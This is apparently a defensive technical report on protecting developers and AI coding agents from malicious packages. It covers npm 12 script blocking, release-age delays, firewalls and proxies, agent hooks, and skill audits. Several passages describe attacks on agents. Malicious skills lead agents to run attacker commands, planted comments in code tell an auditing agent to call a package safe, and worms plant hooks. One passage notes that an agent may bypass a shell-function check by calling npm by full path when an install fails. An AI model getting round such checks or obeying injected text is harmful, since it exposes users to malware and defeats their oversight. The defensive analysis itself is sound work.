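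```json
"allowScripts": {
  "canvas@3.1.0": true,
  "telemetry-pkg": false
}
```

The team commits this file with its code, so the same decisions apply on every team member's machine. A package marked `true` may run its scripts. npm silently skips the scripts of a package marked `false`. It also skips the scripts of an unlisted package, but shows a warning. The allowlist therefore records rejected packages as well as approved ones.

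An approval normally covers one exact version. If the project upgrades to canvas 3.2.0, the entry above no longer matches and npm blocks the script again. Checkmarx warns that attackers may take over a popular package after its users have approved it, and approving only exact versions reduces that risk. An entry can name several exact versions, but npm doesn't accept a range such as "3.1.0 or later", because that would approve versions that don't exist yet. A refusal covers every version of the package and remains in effect after a later command to approve everything.

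Pinning has exceptions. A user can ask for an approval that covers all versions. npm also falls back to approval by name, with a warning, if the project's lockfile doesn't record where a package came from. (The lockfile, package-lock.json, lists the exact version of everything npm installed.)

An attacker might also try to use the name of an approved package. npm lets a project install one package under another's name, and the registry doesn't check that the name inside a package's files matches the name on its registry page. So npm ignores both the folder name and the name in the package's files, and compares each approval with the identity it recorded in the lockfile when it chose the package. A package bundled inside another package's archive has no such record, so the proposal blocks its scripts and gives users no way to approve them.

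npm never examines what a script does. The pending list might show the command `node install.js` but not what install.js contains. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, notes that the list doesn't show whether a script contacts the network, reads environment variables or writes outside its own folder. One contributor has proposed a report that would include these details and mark scripts that have changed since the last approved version. Until npm has something like it, users have to audit the scripts themselves, or they can skip the audit and approve every pending script with `npm approve-scripts --all`.

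The allowlist gives less protection when people run programs through npx, which downloads a package and starts its main program in one step. Many MCP servers start this way. npm still blocks their install scripts unless the user names the package in a flag or a configuration file, but the server's own code then runs with the same permissions the scripts would have had.

### Native builds are covered too

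Some commentary on npm 12 describes native builds as a gap in the new rule. A native module is a package partly written in a language such as C++, and a tool called node-gyp compiles that code on the user's machine. npm runs node-gyp automatically if a package contains a build file named binding.gyp and declares no install script, so a package can run code during installation with nothing suspicious in its package.json. Attackers used this in the "Phantom Gyp" waves of a campaign called Miasma, and Gooding reports that the payload got past scanners that checked only the preinstall and postinstall fields.

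npm 12 does block these builds. GitHub's June announcement says explicitly that a package with a binding.gyp file and no install script "still gets blocked", and the release notice, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), repeats that implicit builds need permission.

The confusion may come from how npm describes and records scripts. The reference page for npm's approval commands lists preinstall, install, postinstall and prepare, but doesn't mention the build file, binding.gyp. The lockfile field that marks packages with install scripts is false for a package that has only a build file. According to the proposal, a pending list drawn from the lockfile alone would miss such packages, so npm must also look for the build file. A custom audit of install scripts needs to include the same check.

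### Builds that stopped working

When npm skips a build, the install still completes, but the program fails later when it tries to load a module that node-gyp never compiled. Gooding names better-sqlite3, bcrypt, node-sass and sharp among the packages that need approval, along with Cypress, Playwright, Puppeteer and Electron, which download a browser or another large program after installation. The `strict-allow-scripts` setting makes npm stop with an error instead of completing the install, so the cause is visible immediately.

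Package authors can avoid the problem by publishing a ready-built file for each operating system as a separate optional package, as esbuild, SWC and Rollup do. npm's proposal counts sharp among these packages, although sharp is also on Gooding's list. Its script probably matters only on machines for which no ready-built file exists.

Worries about breakage delayed the change for years. When npm's developers first discussed it in 2021, a common objection was that too many packages depended on install scripts. Many machines still have the old behaviour. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 install scripts*, a guide for users of that publishing system, notes that Node.js releases up to version 26 come with npm 11, which still runs the scripts and only warns that version 12 will block them. In July, npm's developers said they hoped to bring version 12 to Node.js 24 and 26, but the decision belongs to the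 Node.js release team. Anyone relying on the block should check which version of npm the agent uses.

Projects can get much of npm 12's protection without upgrading. WordPress put its move to npm 12 on hold, and a contributor proposed applying the new defaults on npm 11 instead. The proposed settings refuse Git and remote dependencies, block every dependency's install scripts, and fail the install if a new script appears. If they work as intended, even a project as large as WordPress can do without dependency install scripts.

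### Malicious code can wait until import

The main objection to blocking install scripts is that an attacker doesn't need them. An attacker can move the payload from the postinstall script to the package's main file and wait for someone to import the package. Importing a JavaScript package immediately runs all the code outside its functions. Checkmarx gives an example of a package that starts a shell command this way. NodeSource's *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?* argues that npm has removed the install-time trigger but not a package's ability to run malicious code. A package manager can't remove that ability, because importing works this way in practically every JavaScript runtime.

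npm's proposal replies that many machines install packages without ever importing them. A build server may download hundreds of packages just to combine them into a website's code. Some organisations run `npm install` automatically on every proposed change, and a reviewer can easily miss a new dependency in the lockfile because GitHub hides large changes to such files by default. Typing errors are another case. If a developer types `npm install canvsa`, an install script runs before they can notice the mistake, whereas a package without one does nothing until something imports it. Install scripts may also have more privileges than the finished program, since many people have responded to installation errors by letting npm run scripts as the administrator.

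The Axios attack partly supports this reply. No code imported the extra dependency, so the trojan would have stayed inactive if npm had blocked the script. But the attackers could publish new versions of Axios itself, so they could have put the trojan in a file that every program using Axios imports.

The block also makes it harder for a worm to spread. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm used postinstall scripts to steal maintainers' publishing tokens and released infected versions of their other packages. More than 500 packages were affected, and a new victim only had to install one of them. With scripts off, such a worm would run only when an infected package was imported. This would slow it down more than stop it, because maintainers import their dependencies whenever they run their tests. Still, Gooding writes that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran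 at install time, so the new default blocks the route that attackers have used most. How much malware it will stop depends on how quickly attackers switch to code that runs on import.

Coding agents probably benefit less than build servers, because an agent may install a new package and, within a minute, run the program that imports it. In that case, the block helps mainly if the agent notices a wrong name before running anything, or if the malware is in an indirect dependency that the program never loads.

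### Bun's scanner interface

Bun, a JavaScript runtime with its own package manager, has a standard way to plug in an audit. The user installs a scanner, usually from a security company, and names it in the configuration file bunfig.toml. The scanner is itself an npm package, so the user has to trust it too. Before each install, Bun gives the scanner a list of packages, including indirect dependencies. Bun's *Security* defines four fields for each package.

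| Field | Content | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `name` | The package's name | event-stream |
| `version` | The exact version that Bun has chosen | 3.3.6 |
| `requestedRange` | The version or range that the project or command asked for | ^3.3.0 |
| `tarball` | The address of the archive that Bun will download | An address on the registry |

The scanner gets no files, and the sample scanner in Bun's *Security Scanner API* only compares names and versions with a known bad release. A scanner could download each archive and read the code, but that could take many minutes for a project with hundreds of dependencies, so in practice it will probably look up verdicts its vendor has already computed. For some Git dependencies, the address is empty, and the scanner has to find the code from the repository and commit in the version field.

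The scanner returns a list of advisories, each marked "fatal" or "warn". If any advisory is "fatal", Bun cancels the install and exits with an error. If there are only "warn" advisories, Bun asks the user whether to continue, or stops if it isn't running in a terminal. The scanner's author decides which problems get which level. Scanners can also report known security flaws or unsuitable licences.

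Bun also stops the install if the scanner crashes or reports an error. ClawHub, by contrast, allowed skills on which its audit had returned no verdict. Bun's rule is safer, but an outage at the scanner's vendor can stop a team from installing anything. The rule also depends on how the scanner handles its own failures. If a scanner can't reach its database and returns an empty list, Bun will treat every package as clean.

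Most commands send the scanner all the packages in the project. But if the project's dependencies are already installed, `bun add` with a package name sends only that package, its dependencies and any package whose version changes. If a security company discovers that an installed dependency is malicious, an agent that keeps adding packages this way may not be warned until somebody runs a plain `bun install`.

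### Waiting periods

A waiting period blocks any release younger than a set age. The package manager needs only the release date, so the check takes almost no time and works the same way for every package. During the wait, someone may discover that a release is malicious and the registry may remove it.

npm added a waiting period in February 2026 and left it off by default. The figures for pnpm and Yarn come from JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a support notice from a company whose software stores copies of packages for other firms.

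| Package manager | Setting | Default | Value for seven days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| npm 11.10 and later | `min-release-age` | Off | 7 |
| pnpm 11 and later | `minimumReleaseAge` | One day | 10080 |
| Yarn 4, recent versions | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | One day | 10080 |

For Python, the package manager uv has a similar setting called `exclude-newer`. In a Hacker News comment, postalcoder shows how to set it to "7 days" and notes that npm counts in days, pnpm in minutes and Bun in seconds. Someone who copied npm's value of 7 into pnpm's settings would get a wait of seven minutes, far shorter than pnpm's default.

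Suppose a project uses a seven-day wait and asks npm for the latest version of a package that had a new release yesterday. npm installs the newest version that is more than seven days old. If every matching version is too new, the install fails.

The length of the wait matters because some malware takes longer to find. A one-day wait protects users from a malicious release that the registry removes after six hours, but they may install one that stays up for four days. A seven-day wait protects them from both. But the wait also delays security fixes. A project with a seven-day wait keeps a known flaw for a week after the fix is released, which is a serious risk if attackers are already using the flaw.

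npm applies the wait even to `npm audit fix`, the command that upgrades packages with known flaws. If the repaired version is too new, npm keeps the vulnerable one, prints a warning and exits with an error. The user can then exempt the package by name. The first version of npm's waiting period had no exemptions. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* describes developers asking for them, both to get urgent fixes and to install their own company's packages immediately. Robert warns that an exemption removes the protection exactly where it may be needed most. npm limits the damage somewhat, since an exempt package's own dependencies still have to wait, but a user who adds an exemption for one urgent fix should remember to delete it afterwards.

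Waiting also helps only if someone else examines the release early. If everybody waited seven days, malware that people notice only from its effects on a real machine would reach everyone on the eighth day. Automated scanners reduce this problem because they can read a new release as soon as it appears, without anyone having to install it. But scanners miss some malware, and an attacker can write malware that stays inactive until the usual waiting periods have passed. Reading the code is then the only chance of finding it in time.

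### Who turns a waiting period on

Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, can bring a malicious release into a project very quickly if there is no delay. In July 2025, GitHub added an optional waiting period called a cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined how often projects use it. The paper cites an earlier study in which 56.2% of the update schedules in Dependabot configurations were daily. The cooldown applies only to Dependabot's proposals, so it has no effect when a developer or agent runs `npm install` directly.

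The study covered the 1,462 of GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had turned the cooldown on. Adopters tended to have more contributors and to get more proposals from Dependabot (a median of 54 over the ten months, compared with 19 for the rest). They were also more likely to have published a security policy.

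Two researchers separately read the commit messages and discussions behind each adoption of the cooldown to find the reason for it. They identified a reason in 92 cases, and security was at least part of it in 83. In 43 cases the immediate cause was a warning from a security linter, a tool that checks configuration files for risky settings. This suggests that linters and defaults may have more influence than security advice aimed at maintainers.

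Most adopters used simple settings. The researchers counted settings separately for each type of dependency in a repository, such as npm packages or Docker images. Of the 244 settings with a general delay, 64% used seven days, and the range was 2 to 42 days. Fewer than one in ten configurations set different delays for major and minor updates, and some projects that had started with separate delays later removed them. Projects that changed their general delay always lengthened it, from three or four days to seven.

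No repository had abandoned the cooldown when the study ended. Three Homebrew repositories removed it while their maintainers investigated why Dependabot had stopped proposing updates, but later restored it. This is only weak evidence that people are happy to wait, because adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026 and many projects had used the setting for just a few weeks. The attack on Axios on 31 March may have prompted some projects to adopt it. The study also didn't measure whether a cooldown kept any malicious release out of a project or how long it delayed useful fixes, so the popularity of seven days doesn't show that it is the right length.

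GitHub has since made a three-day cooldown the default for ordinary Dependabot updates. Security updates still arrive immediately, so users don't have to choose between the delay and prompt security fixes, as they do with npm. Projects can change the delay or turn it off, but few probably will, since nine in ten of the repositories in the study never changed the setting.

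## Wrappers and network proxies around the install command

npm and pip have no equivalent of Bun's scanner interface, so anyone who wants a malware check before each install has to add it from outside. A command wrapper reads the install command, works out which packages it would fetch, and checks them before the install begins. A network proxy lets the package manager start and checks each download request on its way to the registry. Tools of both kinds usually look up verdicts that a security company has already reached.

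### Supply Chain Firewall reads the command

*Supply Chain Firewall* is a free wrapper from Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. It works with npm and the Python package managers pip and Poetry. A developer or agent types `scfw run` before the usual command, as in `scfw run npm install react`. The wrapper checks every package the command would install against Datadog's own list of malicious packages and OSV.dev, a public database of malware and security flaws. It also checks each package's release date and any list of findings the user has supplied.

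If any source returns a critical finding, which generally means malware, the wrapper refuses to run the command. For lesser findings, such as a known flaw or a very recent release, it shows the details and asks whether to proceed. In one of Datadog's examples, the wrapper finds a high-severity flaw in urllib3, a popular Python library, and the user cancels the install when asked. When nobody is there to answer, warnings block the install by default, according to Datadog's *Supply Chain Firewall GitHub Action*. Installs by an agent that runs commands without an interactive terminal would presumably be blocked too.

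| Package manager | Oldest supported version | Subcommands that the wrapper inspects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| npm | 7.0 | `install` and its aliases |
| pip | 22.2 | `install` |
| Poetry | 1.7 | `add`, `install`, `sync`, `update` |

By default, the wrapper refuses to run any subcommand in the table if the package manager is too old, because Datadog wants it to block every package that its sources list as malicious. But subcommands outside the table run unchecked, including `npm update` and `npm ci`. `npm ci` installs exactly what the lockfile lists and isn't an alias of `npm install`. The wrapper doesn't cover npx either, so it won't check MCP servers started that way.

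Finding out what an install would fetch can itself be risky. depwal, another wrapper for pip, comes with a warning that `pip install --dry-run`, which is supposed to show what pip would install without installing it, downloads and executes packages available only as source code. Datadog's Supply Chain Firewall may well rely on this option, since the oldest version of pip it supports, 22.2, is the one that introduced it. depwal reduces the risk by checking the packages the user named before it starts pip. In its example, it blocks pandas3, whose name is one character longer than that of the popular library pandas and whose only release dates from 2018.

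### Socket Firewall checks the traffic

Socket Firewall Free also works as a prefix, as in `sfw npm install lodash`, but it doesn't need to parse the command that follows. It starts a temporary HTTP proxy and sends the package manager's traffic through it (Bustad, 2025, *Introducing Socket Firewall*). For each download, the proxy reads the package's name, version and registry from the request, queries Socket's database, and then forwards or blocks the request. This works for `npm ci` as well as `npm install`. The tool supports npm, Yarn and pnpm for JavaScript, pip and uv for Python, and Cargo for Rust.

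What the proxy does depends on how sure Socket is about the package:

| Status in Socket's database | Free version's response |
| --- | --- |
| Malware that a human reviewer has confirmed | Blocks the download |
| Malware that only Socket's AI suspects | Shows a warning and allows the download |
| Version that Socket hasn't scanned | Allows the download |

The difference between suspected and confirmed malware matters most in the first hours of an attack. When attackers compromised the JavaScript package tinycolor in September 2025, Socket's AI flagged the malware within an hour, but the free firewall would only have warned about it until a reviewer confirmed the finding. A warning is weak protection for an agent because the package manager continues the install, and the package's code may run before the agent reads the message, if it reads it at all.

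Bustad justifies not blocking packages on suspicion by noting that the AI also flags harmless ones and that organisations differ in how much risk they accept. Because malware is rare, many of those blocks would probably be mistaken. The free version has no allowlist, so a developer could get past a mistaken block only by not using the firewall. The paid version has an allowlist and lets users choose to block suspected malware and unscanned packages.

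GitLab is testing a similar tool for its customers. Its *glab dependency-firewall npm* describes a command that runs npm, checks each package download against the project's policy, and prints a summary afterwards.

### One install through both designs

Suppose that an agent trying to install the popular library lodash types `lodahs`, the name of a malicious package in Bustad's demonstration, and that both companies have listed that package as malware.

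When an agent runs `scfw run npm install lodahs`, the wrapper first checks that npm is recent enough. It then lists the packages to be installed and finds lodahs in a malware database. It blocks the install before it starts and shows the agent a message that nothing has changed.

With `sfw npm install lodahs`, npm starts normally, gets the package's list of versions, picks one and requests the archive. The proxy blocks this request, so npm can't unpack the package or run any of its code. If lodahs were an indirect dependency of a harmless package, npm might already have downloaded other files by then, but the proxy would still block the malicious archive.

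| What the tool has to catch | Supply Chain Firewall | Socket Firewall Free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware in an indirect dependency | Yes, before the install starts | Yes, when the package manager requests it |
| Malware in the local cache | Yes, by name and version | No |
| Malware from a private registry | Only if one of its sources lists the package | No |
| Malware installed through `npm ci` | No | Yes |
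| Malware installed by calling npm without the prefix | No | No |

Package managers keep downloaded files in a local cache. A wrapper can check cached packages because it works from names and versions. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Supply-Chain Firewall* (2024) shows pip installing nine packages from its cache after the wrapper had checked them. A proxy receives no request for a cached file, so it can't block it. Socket therefore advises users to clear the cache when they start using its firewall. If an agent later calls npm directly, it could add a malicious package to the cache, and the proxy wouldn't catch it in subsequent installs.

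Both designs work less well with private registries. Public malware databases contain little about a company's own packages, although users of Supply Chain Firewall can add their own findings. Socket Firewall Free doesn't support private registries, which affects public packages too, because many companies download them through an internal mirror. According to Socket's *Enterprise Configuration*, an administrator of the paid version lists the company's registries, and the proxy by default blocks any host it doesn't recognise.

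A team may choose a tool for practical reasons. In its guide *Local development security*, Trezor, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, rejects Datadog's wrapper because it doesn't support Yarn, and Socket's because it is closed source and harder to set up. Trezor chose PMG, an open-source tool from SafeDep that wraps Yarn.

### Shell aliases may not reach the agent

People forget to type a prefix, and an agent won't add one unless told to. Several tools therefore change the shell so that a plain `npm install` goes through the check. Safe Chain, a free tool from the security company Aikido, does this for 15 commands, including npx and uvx, which also start MCP servers. The changed commands download through a local proxy that compares each download with Aikido's malware list.

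Aikido's *Shell Integration* explains that Safe Chain's setup adds a line to the shell's startup file, such as .bashrc or .zshrc, to load a function named `npm`. The shell runs a function instead of a program with the same name, so typing `npm` starts Safe Chain, which starts its proxy and then the real npm. Aikido also calls these functions aliases, and Datadog's setup command offers to create ordinary aliases for the same purpose. These functions work only in a shell that has read the startup file, and only if the command uses the plain name. A command with a full path, such as `/usr/bin/python -m pip`, bypasses them.

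Many agents may never load the function. Wu (2026), in *Why alias rm=trash Cannot Stop an AI Agent from rm -rf*, had Claude Code list the aliases in a new shell of the kind it uses for commands. The list contained two built-in aliases and none of Wu's own. Wu concludes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands in non-interactive shells, which don't read .zshrc. The test doesn't prove this, because a new shell would have lacked Wu's aliases whatever the agent's own shell had loaded. *Configure shell commands*, from the documentation for the coding agent Pi, does confirm the behaviour for that agent. Pi starts a new non-interactive shell for each Bash command, and such shells don't expand aliases by default and usually don't load the same startup files as interactive shells.

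This failure is easy to miss because `npm install` still works but skips the check. A user can test for it by having the agent run `npm safe-chain-verify`, which prints "OK: Safe-chain works!" if Safe Chain is active. Running the command in the user's own terminal wouldn't reveal the problem.

The check can be extended to an agent's shell. Pi's `shellCommandPrefix` setting runs setup code before every command. Safe Chain's installer has a `--ci` option, meant for build servers, that creates small programs named after the package managers. These go in a folder at the front of PATH, the list of folders a shell searches for programs. Non-interactive shells use PATH too, so an agent started with that PATH would find these programs first.

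Datadog uses the same PATH method on build servers and warns that an activated Python virtual environment, an isolated set of packages for one project, takes precedence over its wrappers, so plain `pip` runs the environment's own copy. Python developers and coding agents routinely use virtual environments, so this probably bypasses the wrapper more often than calls by full path do. Datadog advises typing `scfw run pip install` inside a virtual environment.

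The proxy can also interfere with a user's existing pip settings. Connections to registries are encrypted, so Safe Chain must make pip trust its own certificate before it can see which package pip is requesting. It does this with a temporary configuration file, which may override the user's settings unless an environment variable points to them. A company that relies on those settings to reach its private registry would need to set that variable.

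### When the threat service is down

A firewall that can't reach its threat service must either block every install or let packages through unchecked. Bun cancels the install if its scanner reports an error. The makers of these three free tools are less clear about what their tools do when a check fails.

Datadog doesn't document what Supply Chain Firewall does if it can't reach its databases. It publishes a monitoring rule for commands that the firewall ran but couldn't verify, so at least some commands run without a verdict. Datadog recommends looking up the installed packages by hand afterwards. The firewall can also reuse data from earlier runs, which might help in a short outage but wouldn't include the newest malware.

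Socket Firewall Free can't work offline, and Socket doesn't specify what it does when npm's registry is reachable but Socket's own service isn't. According to Socket's *Configuration Reference*, the paid version that runs as a company-wide registry allows the package and logs a warning by default if the service is unreachable. It does the same for packages that Socket hasn't scanned. An administrator can change either setting to block.

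Safe Chain downloads its malware list, and a company can host a copy on its own server to depend less on Aikido's. Aikido doesn't document what happens if the list is unavailable. Its sample shell function for manual setup prints a warning and runs npm without protection if Safe Chain itself is missing.

### How much delay the checks add

None of these makers publishes a measured delay. Socket collects latency figures from users of its free firewall but hasn't released them. Datadog's example output includes the line "added 1 package in 226ms", but that figure covers only npm's own work, not the wrapper's check.

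The delay probably depends mostly on the number of packages and how many lookups run at once. If each lookup took 50 milliseconds, checking a project's 300 dependencies would take 15 seconds one at a time, or 1.5 seconds ten at a time. Caching verdicts reduces the wait further, which is why Socket's company-wide version does it.

### Proxies outside the agent's machine

An agent that runs with the user's permissions can bypass a shell function by calling npm by its full path, starting a shell without the function, or editing the startup file. It may do so without bad intentions. If `npm install` fails, an agent may look for another way to finish its task, and calling the npm program directly is an obvious thing to try.

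A proxy on another machine is harder to bypass. Thinkst's *Introducing Package Proxy* (2026) describes an open-source example that needs no software on developers' computers. The newsletter tl;dr sec explains that the company sets the registry address in each package manager to the proxy's address. The proxy checks packages and returns a "not found" error for any that fail. By default it refuses releases less than ten days old. One rule on the proxy covers every package manager, including pip, whose own option takes a fixed date instead of a number of days.

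Thinkst lists several attacks in 2026 that didn't affect it, including compromises of TanStack and Bitwarden packages, and credits the age check in every case. For Bitwarden, it also credits a check for packages whose publisher has switched to a less trustworthy upload method. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a company can also escape an attack if nobody there tries to install the bad version.

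Safe Chain requires releases to be at least 48 hours old. Its proxy removes newer ones from the list of versions that the registry sends back, so npm picks an older release and the install usually succeeds. A wrapper that only approves or rejects a command can't filter that list.

As well as changing the registry's address, the company has to block direct connections from its network to public registries, because an agent can override the address with a flag such as npm's `--registry`. Then, however the agent calls npm, the request either goes through the proxy or fails.

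Replit (2026), whose users build apps online with an AI agent, turned on a hosted version of this design for everyone in June. Its Package Firewall uses Socket's verdicts and covers npm, Yarn, pnpm, pip and Go modules. When the user or the agent runs an install command, the request passes through the firewall at the network level. Users have nothing to set up or configure, so the protection doesn't depend on which shell the agent uses or whether it read a startup file. Replit promises "no perceptible difference" for clean packages, but gives no measurement.

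The agent sees the reason for a block and can correct a misspelt name, choose another package or leave the decision to the user. This feedback is useful because agents make some mistakes that people rarely do. A language model may invent a package name that an attacker has already registered, or recommend a version in which a flaw has been found since the model was trained. Replit's firewall also blocks versions with known flaws, and Replit shows it stopping the agent from installing a flawed version of form-data, a widely used JavaScript package.

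Moving the check to the network makes it harder to avoid but doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. If Socket hasn't flagged a malicious package, Replit's firewall will let it through, just as a local proxy would. Replit describes the firewall only for package installs, so the firewall may not check skills that the agent adds without a package manager.

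## Checks where the agent itself installs a tool

A registry proxy checks only what a package manager downloads from a registry. Agents also add skills and plugins through their own commands and start MCP servers from configuration files. A check on these routes can be an instruction the agent is supposed to follow, a hook in the agent program, a separate proxy, or a rule that a marketplace or administrator enforces.

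### How an install begins in a session

An agent that needs a library usually runs a command such as `npm install` through its shell tool. It can add a skill the same way, with a command such as `npx skills add`, and that skill's instructions can have it install others. The security company Mondoo flagged a skill from Vercel, the company behind skills.sh, that has 3 million installs, because it instructs the agent to add other skills with the flags `-g` and `-y`. The `-g` flag makes a new skill available in all the user's projects, and `-y` skips the confirmation question.

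Users can add plugins from a marketplace, a catalogue that the agent program reads. A plugin may include SessionStart hooks, shell commands that run at the start of every session, before the user types anything. Red Hat (2026) warns that a compromised SessionStart hook can install packages, so a user who approves the plugin once may be permitting many later installs.

MCP servers that run on the user's machine often have the same property. The configuration entry for an invented server called weather-mcp might look like this:

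```json
"weather": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "weather-mcp"]
}
```

The agent program runs this command each time it starts the server, usually at the beginning of a session. npx downloads the package if it isn't in the cache, then runs it. Because the entry names no version, recent versions of npm also check the registry for a newer release and run that instead. If an attacker publishes a malicious version, the user's machine can install and run it the next time the user opens the agent, without anyone approving the new version. The Python equivalent, uvx, normally reuses its cached copy, but it downloads the package again if someone clears the cache or the entry specifies the latest version.

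Pinning the entry to one version, as in `weather-mcp@1.4.2`, keeps the server's own code from changing. Its dependencies can still change, because most packages accept a range of dependency versions and npx selects from that range again whenever it rebuilds its cached copy.

| How the install begins | What starts it | Would a check on the agent's tool calls see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `npm install` or `pip install` | The agent, through its shell tool | Yes |
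| `npx skills add` | The agent, through its shell tool | Yes |
| Plugin marketplace | Usually the user, in the agent program | Usually not |
| MCP server entry with npx or uvx | The agent program, at launch | No |

### An instruction to run an audit

starbuck100's *AgentAudit* is a skill that instructs the agent never to install anything before running a checking script. The script looks up the package in an online database, compares a hash of its files with the recorded one, and returns a trust score from 0 to 100. The agent should proceed at 70 or above, ask the user between 40 and 69, and refuse below 40. If the database is unreachable, it should warn the user and wait for a decision.

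When the database has no entry, the agent is supposed to audit the package itself. It downloads the files without installing them and writes down what the package should do. It then collects suspicious code without rating it, and afterwards judges each item against the expected behaviour. The agent uploads its result, which other agents rely on. An attacker might register several agents and use them to upload clean reports on a malicious package.

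starbuck100 reports no false alarms on 11 test packages, compared with 42% for the previous version. Eleven is too few to establish much. An audit with a true false-positive rate of 20% would still get through 11 harmless packages without a false alarm about one time in twelve (0.8 to the eleventh power). starbuck100 gives no recall.

The larger weakness is that the agent can skip the check. starbuck100 calls the gate "cooperative and instruction-based" and acknowledges that the operating system doesn't enforce it, so nothing stops the agent from running `npm install` without the script. Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* notes that a model might skip an instructed step when a change looks trivial or the context is long. The audit also requires the agent to read untrusted code, where an attacker can leave a comment telling it to report the package as safe.

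AgentAudit also calls for a check before the first use of any MCP server. By then the agent program has normally started the server, so the server's code has already run. The check wouldn't cover a new version that npx fetches at a later launch.

Such instructions are easy to add and work in many agents. They probably protect better against an agent's own mistakes, such as a misspelt package name, than against an attacker who can influence what the agent reads. ClawHub gives AgentAudit itself the status "Warn", perhaps partly because a rule that claims to override all other instructions resembles prompt injection. ClawHub's *Skill Scanner*, a checklist unrelated to the Cisco scanner in the tests above, also doesn't block installs automatically.

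### A hook that can refuse a command

A hook is a script or other check that the agent program runs at a fixed point in a session. The program starts it without relying on the model. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI all have hooks that run before a tool call.

Anthropic documents a Claude Code hook that blocks dangerous deletions, and a check on installs would work the same way. Suppose Claude decides to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder. Before the shell starts, Claude Code compares the tool's name, Bash, with the name in the hook's settings, and then compares the command with the pattern `rm *`. Both match, so Claude Code starts the hook's script and sends it the full command. The script finds `rm -rf` and returns the decision "deny" with a reason. Claude Code cancels the call and shows Claude the reason. If the command had been `npm test`, the second comparison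 would have failed and the script would not have started.

Cursor's *Hooks* includes a sample input for an install, with the command `npm install` and the folder `/project`. It has no package names, because a plain `npm install` takes them from the project's files. The hook has to read those files to find the names, as a command wrapper does. A hook can also change the command before it runs. Cursor's sample replaces `npm install` with `npm ci`, and a hook could also add a prefix such as `sfw`, so that the agent's installs go through Socket Firewall even when the agent omits the prefix.

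Endor Labs, a software security company, offers a commercial hook of this kind. Apostolopoulos and Scott (2025), in *Bringing Malware Detection Into AI Coding Workflows with Cursor Hooks*, describe how the hook checks packages against the company's malware database when Cursor's agent runs `npm install` or `pip install`. If it finds a match, it blocks the command before any install script runs. They don't report how much malware the hook catches or how long the check takes.

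A hook's refusal holds even in the mode where Claude Code runs commands without asking the user, according to Crosley. This makes hooks useful for agents that work unattended. But by default a broken hook lets the command through:

| What happens to the hook | Claude Code's default | Cursor's default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It returns "deny" or exits with code 2 | Blocks the call | Blocks the call |
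| It exits with code 1, the usual sign of an error | Lets the call continue | Lets the call continue |
| It times out | Lets the call continue | Lets the call continue |

A mistyped script path has the same effect in Claude Code, which shows an error notice but doesn't block the call. Users can change this by setting `onFailure` to "block" in Claude Code or `failClosed` to true in Cursor. Anyone who uses a hook as a security gate should change this setting, then test the hook with a missing script.

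Even a working hook doesn't cover every install. If the agent runs `./setup.sh` and that script contains `npm install`, the hook receives only the command `./setup.sh`, so it can't check the install unless it also opens the file. On Windows, Claude may use PowerShell, and a hook set to match only Bash won't run. Claude Code's pre-call hook runs only when Claude calls a tool, so it presumably doesn't run when Claude Code itself starts an MCP server through npx. A SessionStart hook runs closer to when the server starts but can't block the session.

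Malware can also tamper with hooks. Tenable, another security company, found that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm searches a developer's home folder for the configuration files of Claude Code, Cursor and other coding tools, then adds a hook that runs the malware whenever a session starts. Malware that can edit those files could also remove a security hook. Companies can reduce this risk by putting hooks in settings that administrators manage. In Claude Code, a user's own settings can't turn these hooks off.

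### Few agents check skills by default

Users who don't set up hooks depend on their agent's built-in checks. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 11 open-source agents that load skills and found that only OpenClaw and Hermes Agent scanned skills at install time. OpenClaw's scanner ignored SKILL.md, so it could not have caught a skill such as money-radar, whose harmful content was in its written instructions. Hermes Agent's scanner read the instructions but only compared them with fixed patterns. The paper was published in September and tested a version of OpenClaw from May, so OpenClaw's scanner may have improved since.

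An agent could use a skill's origin to be more careful, for instance by asking the user before it runs a command that a skill suggested. Wang and colleagues found that three agents considered origin, and all three used it to approve more actions automatically:

- Qwen Code reads a list of permitted tools from the skill's header and approves those tools without asking. The skill's author writes that list.
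- OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without a question.
- Pochi classes the loading of a skill as a read-only action, which needs no approval.

The researchers then wrote test skills to see whether a skill's instructions could make the agents do harm, such as running an attacker's command or revealing a file. With the agents in permissive modes, they confirmed 104 vulnerabilities, each a separate route through an agent's code. Of these, 89 were in the eight agents that had approval settings. The researchers repeated those 89 attacks under the strictest settings that worked without a user present, and 31 (35%) still succeeded.

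In 22 of the 31 cases, the settings didn't cover the action. OpenClaw's approval rules, for example, applied to shell commands but not to its tools for reading and writing files. In the other nine, a rule did cover the action, but the agent never checked it. One version of Kimi Code CLI let users write rules that forbade certain tools, then failed to load them. No attacks succeeded against OpenCode, Cline or Mistral Vibe under strict settings. This may slightly overstate how well their settings worked, because some of the 58 attacks that failed across all the agents left no sign that an approval setting had blocked them.

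Installing a text as a skill also seems to give it more influence over the agent. When the researchers pasted the bodies of the 104 skills into the chat as ordinary messages, only 33 of the attacks worked. In several agents, the model is instructed to read and follow any installed skill that fits the task, but no such instruction covers pasted messages. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because all 104 skills had already succeeded, some after several rewrites. An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so some of them would probably have failed on a second attempt even as installed skills.

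### SkillGate's proxy and command shim

A check can also run as a separate program between the agent and the source of an extension. SkillGate, from Yang and colleagues, does this in two places. Setting up its proxy takes a one-line change in the agent's configuration. The proxy audits the tool call results, documents and prompt templates that MCP servers return. If it blocks a reply, the agent receives an error message instead.

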